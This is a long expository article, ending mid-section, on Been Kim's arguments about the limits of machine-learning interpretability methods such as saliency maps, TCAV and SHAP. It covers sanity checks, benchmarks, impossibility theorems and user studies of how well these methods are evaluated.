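# Been Kim on the limits of interpretability methods and how to evaluate them

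## Kim's position and the 2017 tutorial with Finale Doshi-Velez

Been Kim is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind who works on interpretability, the study of how to make machine-learning models' behaviour understandable to people. She helped create several of the field's tools, including SmoothGrad, which gives clearer pictures of the pixels an image classifier responds to, and TCAV, which measures how much a human concept such as "stripes" contributes to a prediction of "zebra". On her web page, Kim writes of building tools "and tools to criticize them". Since 2017 she has argued that many explanation methods, including some of her own, give people unjustified confidence. She wants researchers to test each method on cases where they already know the right answer, and to check what people can do with it.

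An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and usually one of its outputs, and returns an account of why the model produced that output. For images a familiar kind is the saliency map, a picture in which the pixels that mattered to the prediction stand out. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave a basic recipe. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score that a network computes for class $c$ (say, "junco", a small bird) on an image $I$. If the score were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network computes nothing so simple, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

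$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to one pixel value, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in that value. The map shows the size of each derivative and ignores its sign. For a colour image, it shows the largest size among each pixel's colour channels. A single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, so the map takes very little compute.

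It is less clear whether a large derivative means that a feature is important. If the score rises steeply as a feature changes and then levels off, the derivative is zero on the flat stretch, even though the feature may be exactly what separates one class from the other. Kim (2021) drew this case in *Interpretability*, her tutorial at a machine-learning summer school. A second difficulty comes from treating inputs one at a time. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) presented it as a quiz in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the quiz, profit is the number of books bought times the price times a currency rate. Between 2016 and 2017, these inputs rise from 4, 1 and 3 to 5, 2 and 4, and profit rises from 12 to 40. Changing each input alone, with the others at their old values, adds 3, 12 and 4, which accounts for 19 of the 28 increase.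 The remaining 9 comes from inputs changing together, and a method that credits each input separately has no obvious way to assign it.

### "You know it when you see it"

The quiz was a small part of the tutorial, which was mainly about evidence. Kim and co-presenter Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, had made the argument earlier that year in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). They found two habits in the literature. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and concluded that it was interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or linear models with few non-zero weights, and then published an algorithm for finding the best model in that class. In their view, both habits relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you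 see it".

They saw some value in this, since an explanation that looks sensible to people has passed a first test, and people are the right subjects for it. But the test cannot settle whether all the models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, meaning typical examples that stand for a group. On the slide with this complaint about published work, Kim added that she "had definitely also made these claims in my work". She then discussed her own 2016 experiment, in which people saw examples from two groups and had to say which group a new item belonged to. The experiment measured performance but gave no way to compare one paper's result with another's, and on the slide she called for measurements that generalise.

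Others had raised the same doubt a year earlier. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covered several different ideas. He separated transparency, where a person can grasp how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, where a person gets useful information about an output without learning the mechanism. He argued that a claim about interpretability meant little until its author chose one definition and showed that the model met it. In a 2016 workshop talk, *Why Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez compared wanting interpretability to wanting "good predictions", which is entirely reasonable but useless until someone turns it into a measurable need, such as high average accuracy on test data. These similar arguments were hardly independent, since the talk reported joint work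 with Kim, Lipton thanked Kim for her comments, and Kim co-organised both of the workshops involved.

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Most of the wording comes from a dictionary, but they added "to a human", and the rest of their argument depends on that phrase. If an explanation has to be understandable to a person, inspecting the model alone cannot establish that it is interpretable. They conceded that a formal definition of "explanation" was still out of reach and proposed to work toward one through experiments.

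### When a model needs explaining

Many systems work without explaining anything. According to the paper, an explanation is worth having when a problem is underspecified (the paper's term is "incompleteness"), meaning that the problem statement has a gap that neither more data nor a cleverer algorithm can fill. This differs from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason with. When a problem is underspecified, the number the system optimises leaves out something people care about.

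The tutorial's leading case comes from a mid-1990s project on the cost of health care, which built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.) A third system, which produced readable rules, learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used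 the pattern to decide admissions would have sent asthmatics home, even though they especially needed hospital care.

More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma rule. The models predicted who would die under the treatment patients had received, but the hospitals wanted to know who would die without it, and accuracy scores don't measure this difference. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried about what else it might have learned, for example that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

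The story is a good argument for looking inside a model, but a weaker one for explanation methods such as saliency maps. Researchers found the asthma rule because a readable model trained on the same data displayed it, not by explaining the neural network. Caruana and colleagues drew the same lesson. They fitted a newer type of readable model to records of 14,199 patients and got an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again showed the asthma effect, along with similarly suspicious effects for chronic lung disease and chest pain.

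Kim and Doshi-Velez gave other kinds of underspecification more briefly:

- **Safety.** Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so nobody can test them all.
- **Debugging.** An engineer knows that a system goes wrong and wants to know why.
- **Science.** A researcher wants new knowledge, and there is no complete way to state in advance what would count as knowledge.
- **Mismatched objectives.** A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep taking the drug. Several drugs may treat the same depression with different side effects, and only the patient can say which to risk.
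- **Law and ethics.** A statute may demand an explanation, or a lender may want to avoid forms of discrimination that it has not thought to list.

By the same reasoning, explanations are sometimes unnecessary. If errors have no serious consequences, as with serving advertisements, the prediction is enough. If a problem is well studied and the system has proved reliable in practice, as with aircraft collision avoidance, people can rely on it without an explanation of each decision. The tutorial added a case where explanations do harm because they let people game the system. Where researchers have defined a concern formally, as they have for some kinds of privacy and fairness, they can test for it directly and may not need interpretability.

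### Clapping, stomping and knowing enough

The tutorial used a game to challenge the idea that using readable models, as the asthma case might suggest, solves the problem. Kim showed a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer, and asked the audience to follow it for a given input and perform the action at the end: right, left, clap or stomp. The input was a list of facts: ICML, 2017, Australia, kangaroo, sunny. The first tree had three questions, the next had about ten, and the last had more than twenty, with the same features repeated on different branches. Kim then asked whether anyone could explain the overall logic of the last tree or guess which feature mattered most across many inputs.

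The game is only a demonstration, because nobody timed the audience or counted mistakes. But it does distinguish two senses of "readable model", since a patient person can trace one input through a large tree and get the right answer without knowing what the tree does in general. Other formats also get harder to understand as they grow. The tutorial's rule list reached thirteen lines, each of which applies only if every line above it has failed. Its rule set began with two conditions for going to the beach and ended with fifteen, the last being "just feel like it".

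Lipton had reached the same conclusion by argument. He wrote that most people could work through a linear model with 20 weights by hand but few would claim to hold a thousand in mind, so a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list is no more interpretable, in that sense, than a deep network. Even a short linear model can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) timed people as they used rule sets and found that the kind of complexity also mattered, since extra lines and newly introduced concepts slowed readers much more than repeated variables did.

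Kim and Doshi-Velez held that trees and rules may well suit a particular job, but that no format suits every job. They therefore argued that interpretability requires "knowing enough for your downstream tasks", not understanding every bit of a model for every data point, which is impossible anyway. Kim later illustrated the point with a chainsaw in Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019). She does not fully understand how a chainsaw works, but the manual tells her how to use it without losing her fingers, and she would rather have it than spend five hours with a handsaw. She distinguished this aim of understanding enough to use a tool safely from a second branch of research, which studies networks as scientific objects in full detail.

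"Enough" would mean little if nobody had to show that the threshold had been reached, so the tutorial emphasized evaluation.

### Three levels of evaluation

The paper sorts evaluations by how close they come to the real use of an explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation. This is cheap, quick and easy to optimise, but its validity is low. On one slide, Doshi-Velez and Kim asked whether an explanation with 5 units would really save more patients than one with 10. They thought this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments on people had validated the stand-in, but also accepted it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

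In human-grounded evaluation, people, usually without special training, do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (correct or not) from an explanation and an input, or say what change to the input would produce a different output. The cost and validity of this method fall between those of the other two kinds of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, or part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher counts errors found or patients helped. This directly tests whether explanations help with the task they are meant for, but it is slow and expensive, and its results are hard to compare across applications. The paper recommends using explanations written by other people as a baseline.

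An invented example shows how the levels can give different results. A hospital has two rule lists, one with 4 rules and one with 12, that predict which emergency patients are at high risk of dying. They are equally accurate on past records. The hospital scores each list by its length, then asks 200 members of the public to predict what each list will output for a series of made-up patients, and finally assigns 10,000 real patients at random to doctors using one list or the other.

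| Level | Measure | 4-rule list | 12-rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Number of rules | 4 | 12 |
| Human-grounded | Outputs that lay people predict correctly | 94% | 79% |
| Application-grounded | Deaths among 10,000 patients | 300 | 230 |

The short list does better on the first two tests but worse on the last, which matters most. Suppose this is because the longer list has a rule for patients on steroids, which can hide a fever. Doctors recognise why the rule matters and look again at patients they would have sent home, while a member of the public sees only one more line to keep track of. Few researchers would start with the last test, because it took 20,000 patients, while the first score took a minute to compute. The middle test was still useful, because if people had predicted the long list's output no better than chance, the hospital would have had reason to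 rewrite it before using it on a ward.

How often cheap measures mislead in this way is an empirical matter, and in 2017 nobody knew. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed it among their open problems. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, from which statistical methods might extract the factors that make an explanation work. They admitted that filling it would be expensive, since every cell is an experiment in a real application. Meanwhile they offered guesses at the factors, and the tutorial asked authors to report five of them:

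- **Global or local.** Does the user want the general pattern, such as what governs the formation of galaxies, or the reason for one decision, such as a refused loan?
- **Time budget.** A doctor at the bedside has moments; a scientist may have days.
- **Severity of underspecification.** "Stop if there is an obstacle within two metres" leaves a small gap. "Make a safe autonomous car" leaves an enormous one.
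- **Cognitive chunks.** These are the basic units in which a person takes in an explanation. The slide set LMCI, AIU, PSNI beside ICML, UAI, NIPS. The letters are the same, but a machine-learning researcher reads the second row as three conferences and the first as eleven letters.
- **Audience training.** An expert's background determines which chunks are available. A clinician already files autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions.

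The first three factors describe the problem, and the last two describe the explanation and its reader. The paper has a longer list and calls its entries hypotheses, which is accurate because it offers no data that these factors matter more than others. Its firmest requirement is more modest, that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper that claims to help doctors should test its method on doctors, or at least on people doing a closely related task, while a paper that claims only to produce shorter rule lists may count rules.

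### The harder line of 2021

By the 2021 summer school, Kim had several years of results, including experiments in which some saliency maps barely changed after she and her colleagues randomised the network's weights. Much of her tutorial there repeated the 2017 one, including the growing decision trees, but the tone was sharper. Kim opened by declining to survey methods, because "focusing on more methods is not what we need". She told researchers to evaluate with the end task in mind, and warned that "users like the explanation" is uninformative.

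That last remark implies that a study with human subjects is not always better than none, although the earlier framework could easily be read to suggest that it is. If a study asks people only whether they like an explanation, a method that produces pleasing pictures will pass even if the pictures have nothing to do with the model. Lipton had warned in 2016 that methods tuned to satisfy people's subjective demands could produce plausible falsehoods. Kim's own reason, which she gave in the interview with Quanta Magazine, was that people are gullible and easily fooled into trusting something.

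Kim therefore rejected trust as the goal. According to the 2021 slides, helping people distrust a model is often more important than helping them trust it. This was a change of emphasis for her, since Lipton had cited her 2015 doctoral thesis as an example of work that justified interpretability by its contribution to trust. The newer view fits the asthma case better, because the readable rule was valuable there for giving doctors a reason to keep a more accurate model away from patients.

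The order of testing had also changed. In 2017, evaluations without people depended on earlier experiments with people to show that a measure such as sparsity was worth computing. In 2021, Kim put the tests without people first. She said researchers should build datasets in which they know what the model must be using, or ask what she called crazy questions, such as whether an explanation stays the same when the model's predictions become garbage. A method that fails such a test is wrong about the model, however much people like it, and she told the students there is no point in testing it on humans until it passes.

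## Do explanations track the model? Tests with known answers

Kim's example of a crazy question was whether an explanation stays the same when a model's predictions become garbage. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, including Kim, had already answered it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) before she put it to the summer school. They tested a range of feature attributions, methods such as saliency maps that score each input feature by importance. They reasoned that a map must depend on a model to explain it. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, depends only on the image, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

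Most of the methods they tested start from the derivative of the class score and differ in what they do with it:

- The gradient is the map of Simonyan and colleagues. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image.
- Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image, usually all black, to the real one, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images.
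- Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through every ReLU, a network unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for the rest.
- GradCAM takes derivatives at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that heat map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

### Randomising weights and labels

The main test used Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers replaced its learned weights with random numbers block by block, starting at the output. It took 17 steps to replace them all, and the researchers redrew every map at each step. They also randomised one layer at a time with the rest intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

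They compared each new map with the original in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which are high when both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. One kept the sign of each attribution, so evidence for a class and evidence against it counted as opposites, and the other ignored the sign. The third measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth was a correlation between their edge directions.

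In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them to more than 95% training accuracy. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. A method that gives it the same map as a properly trained network cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed in both tests, so the paper counts them as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation map, but the map still covered most of the digit and would have looked plausible to anyone who saw it on its own.

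For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the measure. The outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible after several blocks of randomisation, and the unsigned correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. Both methods multiply a quantity that depends on the network by one that depends only on the image, so the image remains visible even when the first quantity becomes noise. The effect is strongest for pictures that are mostly black, such as MNIST digits.

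Even an untrained network can produce a saliency map full of edges. Adebayo and colleagues explained this using a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides a 3-by-3 filter across the image. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Both that pattern and the derivative are constant across a uniform region and change at an edge.

In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, Kim (2023) described the result more broadly than the 2018 paper had. She said that explanations from a randomised network are "virtually indistinguishable" from those of the trained one, and showed two maps that she had swapped without the audience noticing. In the paper, those words describe one pair of Guided Backpropagation maps, made from an X-ray of a child's bones. The paper's general claim concerns "some" methods, and its authors hoped it would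 lead to better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods that fully passed, which supports Kim's broader claim if a split result counts as a failure. But the plain gradient, the simplest method, did change when the network was randomised, as it should.

### What the critics showed

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected early. Their *A Note about* (2018) responded to a workshop paper that preceded the full study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), also by Adebayo, Gilmer, Goodfellow and Kim. They attributed their method's apparent insensitivity on MNIST to the way the workshop paper had measured it. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline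 always assigns these pixels zero attribution, so any two maps of the same image agree on most pixels, even if the maps come from different networks. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. Two random vectors with half their entries zero in the same places have a rank correlation above 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized and settled near 0.4, about what you get by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. When they restored the signs, it fell to zero. They did not conclude that the method was trustworthy, and they agreed that careless visualization can lose the information, since people look at pictures rather than numbers. The full study reports correlations with and without signs. Their note explains much of the split result, but not the failure of Guided Backpropagation.

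Yona and Greenfeld (2021) took up that case in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network happens to represent the image reasonably well, a correct map of that network might highlight the digit, just as a correct map of the trained network would. The two maps should then be similar. On this view, the choice of task confounds the test because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use.

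They therefore designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network had to differ from the right map for an untrained one. In one task, they joined a picture from one group of ImageNet classes to a picture from another, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso for this network, and both halves for an untrained one. So Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned. But the evidence is example maps from tasks built to bring out the difference, and an engineer with an ordinary photograph classifier is in the situation where the method failed.

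*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) do badly when researchers randomise the model, but both clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test, in which researchers blur the regions that a map marks as important and measure how far the model's confidence falls. Binder and colleagues, several of whom had helped to invent LRP, blamed the randomisation test, partly because of how SSIM treats noise. For each pair of patches, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares their average values by a factor that depends on their covariance, which is high when the strong and weak pixels fall in the same places in both. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero, so the second factor and the product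 are close to zero. The test rewards low similarity, so a method that draws pure noise gets an almost perfect score, and noisy methods such as the gradient get an unfair advantage.

The rest of the argument is that a network with random top layers is still partly the old network. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the model.

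This argument no longer applies at the end of the cascade, where no trained layer remains. The Guided Backpropagation maps still resembled the originals there, and the only remaining defense of the method is the point about untrained networks and simple images.

All these critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, likewise presents passing the randomisation test as a necessary condition. The test is still useful as a yes-or-no check, but it cannot rank the methods that pass, and passing proves little. If a method fails because its maps look the same for a trained and an untrained classifier, an engineer cannot use them to tell which of the two she has.

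### Planting the right answer

The occlusion test may not be reliable enough to settle this dispute. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined scores of this kind, which are meant to measure faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on one network trained to recognise small colour photographs. When they replaced the most important pixels with the average colour, gradient × input scored best. When they used random colours, SHAP, a method described below, scored best. When they removed the *least* important pixels first, the ranking reversed and the edge detector was among the best.

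The scores also ranked the methods differently from one image to the next. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance, the highest agreement for any score was 0.48. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues stressed that their results, which came from one network, show only that such scores can mislead. They attributed the difficulty to the lack of ground truth, a known right answer to check a map against.

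In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) tried to build a test with a known answer. They cut out objects such as dogs and backpacks and pasted them into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 100,000 images from ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They called the benchmark BAM, though it appears as BIM in Kim's slides. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene, so a dog doesn't help the second network recognise a bedroom.

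Yang and Kim checked that the two networks had learned as intended by removing the objects from the images. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An object such as a dog therefore matters more to the object network, although nobody knows exactly how much it matters to either. They used this to create three scores that test for false positives, where a map highlights something that matters little to the network.

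| Score | What it compares | Right answer | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model contrast | The object's attribution in the two networks | Much higher in the object network | TCAV, GradCAM |
| Input dependence | In the scene network, the object and the piece of scene it covers | The object gets less | GradCAM, gradient |
| Input independence | One region before and after the addition of a dog-like pattern, tuned so that the output hardly moves | Attribution changes by less than 10% | GradCAM, gradient |

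The methods did worst on the last score. For more than 80% of images, most methods other than GradCAM and the gradient gave much more importance to the dog-like pattern, even though it had almost no effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation again outlined the dog regardless of its importance.

Kim helped develop two of the methods, TCAV and SmoothGrad. TCAV did best on model contrast, but the other scores do not apply to it because it does not explain single images. SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient on model contrast and worse on the other scores.

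To vary how much the dog mattered, Yang and Kim trained ten more scene networks. The first had dogs in all the images of one scene class, the second in two classes, and so on up to ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, removing the dog cut it from 95% to 93%. TCAV and GradCAM scores closely tracked this decline in the dog's effect, while the other methods' scores barely reflected it.

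The test images have dogs pasted into them, so a method that does well here may still fail on natural photographs. Yang and Kim claimed only that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. They offered the scores as a check that takes few resources and can be run before any study with people.

### A limit that no amount of tuning removes

These experiments test particular methods on particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, including Kim, 2022) proves a result about a whole class of methods. It treats reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. For example, a user wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score in a loan model, and she has to decide from the attribution for income alone.

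The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the attribution for feature $j$, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be a single reference case or the whole training set. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the entire model. Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild conditions on the model. So does SHAP, a popular method that switches features from their baseline to their actual values in every possible order and averages each feature's effect.

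An invented example shows the problem with both properties, although they sound desirable. An applicant earns $40,000, the baseline is a person who earns $20,000, and income is the only feature. Completeness requires the attribution to income to equal the score at $40,000 minus the score at $20,000.

| Model | Score at $20,000 | At $35,000 | At $40,000 | At $45,000 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
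| Rising | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Falling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A pay rise moves the outputs of the rising and falling models in opposite directions, but both models get an attribution of zero. The flat model's output doesn't change, yet it gets a large attribution. Suppose that when the user sees a zero, she answers "falling" with probability $h$ and "rising" otherwise. She is right about the falling model with probability $h$ and about the rising model with probability $1-h$, so her average accuracy across the two is 1/2, the same as if she had tossed a coin.

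The general proof works in the same way. For any two local behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, one can bend the models outside the neighbourhood of interest until their attributions match. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the null hypothesis ("rising"), that the user keeps it, and sensitivity the lowest probability, over all models that fit the alternative ("falling"), that she rejects it. Then for every complete and linear method

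$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and guessing at random already achieves equality. The proof assumes that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood and that the models under consideration can take bent, piecewise linear shapes, as ordinary neural networks can. For purely linear models the result does not hold, and most attribution methods work.

Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the average case for very simple models, to address the objection that the previous result is a worst case and that real networks are not built to deceive anyone. Their example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x=1$, with a baseline whose mean is zero and mean square is one half. The slope is $2a-1$ and the attribution is $a/2-1$, so they have opposite signs whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2. If $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, that happens about 29% of the time.

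They also ran experiments on five standard tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and wine origins, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested two practical questions. The first, about recourse, was whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it. The second, about spurious features, was whether changing a feature would noticeably change the output. It should not if the feature is, for example, a watermark on an X-ray. They found the true answers by changing the feature and running the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case.

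The theorem does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one input. These methods sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data, but on images they too were close to guessing. For small enough changes to a feature, the gradient provably shows whether the output responds, while complete and linear methods still have no such guarantee. The image experiments were a severe test because each feature was a single pixel, and people usually read a saliency map by regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments did not test them.

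In her talk, Kim presented the theorem as the proof that had been missing since 2018, but it covers only some of the methods tested that year. It does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, which failed the randomisation tests most clearly, because that method is not complete. Integrated Gradients is the main method that both the theorem and the tests cover, and its 2018 result was mixed.

People commonly take a Shapley value (the quantity SHAP computes) close to zero to mean that a feature has no effect, and the theorem matters most for this use. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in *Nature* that concluded from such values that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that the values alone could not establish this, though the conclusion may still be true.

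*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributions for groups of features, complains that the theorem comes without a clear way forward. It does come with an alternative, though not a new attribution method: run the model many times on altered inputs and see what happens. To find out whether a model uses a feature, change the feature at random $n$ times and answer yes if the output ever moves past a threshold. This never accuses a model that ignores the feature. If the output can change no faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, the test catches a model that responds by at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ with probability of at least

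$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, a response of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five runs are enough for 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 for just over 90%. The user also has to decide beforehand which feature, what range and how large a response she cares about. Kim still saw saliency maps as a useful source of hypotheses in low-stakes exploratory work, where nobody can yet be that specific.

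## Do explanations help people? Tests with users

None of the tests so far involved a user. An explanation could pass all of them and still not help, because the person reading it may draw the wrong conclusion. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, also tested whether people could tell from saliency maps what a network was relying on.

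They wanted an alternative to maps because a map scores pixels, while people think in terms of things like stripes. To test for stripes with TCAV, a user collects a few dozen photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that one of its internal layers produces for each image. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its dividing boundary is the concept activation vector, $v$, which points from "random" towards "striped". For an image $x$ with activations $f(x)$, the effect of the concept on the class score $h$ is the slope in that direction:

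$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

The TCAV score for "zebra" is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. Even a meaningless set of photographs yields a vector, so the user repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, and drops the concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

To compare TCAV with saliency maps, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. For one network, the word always matched the picture. For the others, they made the captions less reliable by replacing some or all of them with random words such as "rabbit". They measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, expecting low accuracy if the network had relied on the words. All four networks relied more on the picture than the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers this depended on how many captions were wrong.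 The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

The researchers then showed saliency maps to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker judged one network, using maps from Integrated Gradients and from SmoothGrad. For each class and method, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network and how confident they were in their answer. Workers identified the right cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method led people to the right cue, the other did not, so using both would not have shown them which cue mattered more to the network.

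The experiment is evidence against the maps, but it is not evidence that people do better with concepts, because the workers never saw TCAV scores. It also doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or the workers misread them.

### Quality testers and hidden faults

Choosing between two cues is a simplified task, which makes this a human-grounded evaluation. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which Kim co-authored, used a task closer to a real job. Fifty-four people, recruited through a university mailing list, played the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Most had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a network had predicted, and saliency maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave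 a reason.

One condition had no fault. The other four had planted bugs:

- **Background.** Each breed had its own scenery, in the training pictures and in the test pictures. Beagles appeared in a canyon and pugs on a highway.
- **Labels.** The network learned from training pictures with random labels.
- **Weights.** The researchers replaced the network's top layer with random numbers.
- **Unfamiliar breeds.** A sound network had to classify breeds that were not in its training data.

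The researchers made the maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, partly because these methods had done better than others in randomisation tests.

The testers firmly rejected the networks with bad labels, random weights or unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Someone who knows what a pug looks like can tell without a map that "Great Pyrenees" is the wrong prediction. Adebayo and colleagues warned that people might behave differently on a task they know nothing about, where wrong predictions would not stand out.

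The background bug is a better test of the maps, because a network that recognises canyons will usually label a beagle in a canyon correctly, so its labels alone rarely reveal the bug. The maps seem to have helped. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the faulty network and 4 for the sound one, and most testers of the faulty network said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both networks. Some testers still recommended the faulty network. Every tester saw maps, so nobody knows how the testers would have done without them.

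When a map highlights a strange background, a user can easily suspect that the model relies on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Kim, considered a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). An engineer receives a network that diagnoses knee arthritis from X-rays, and she does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the disease.

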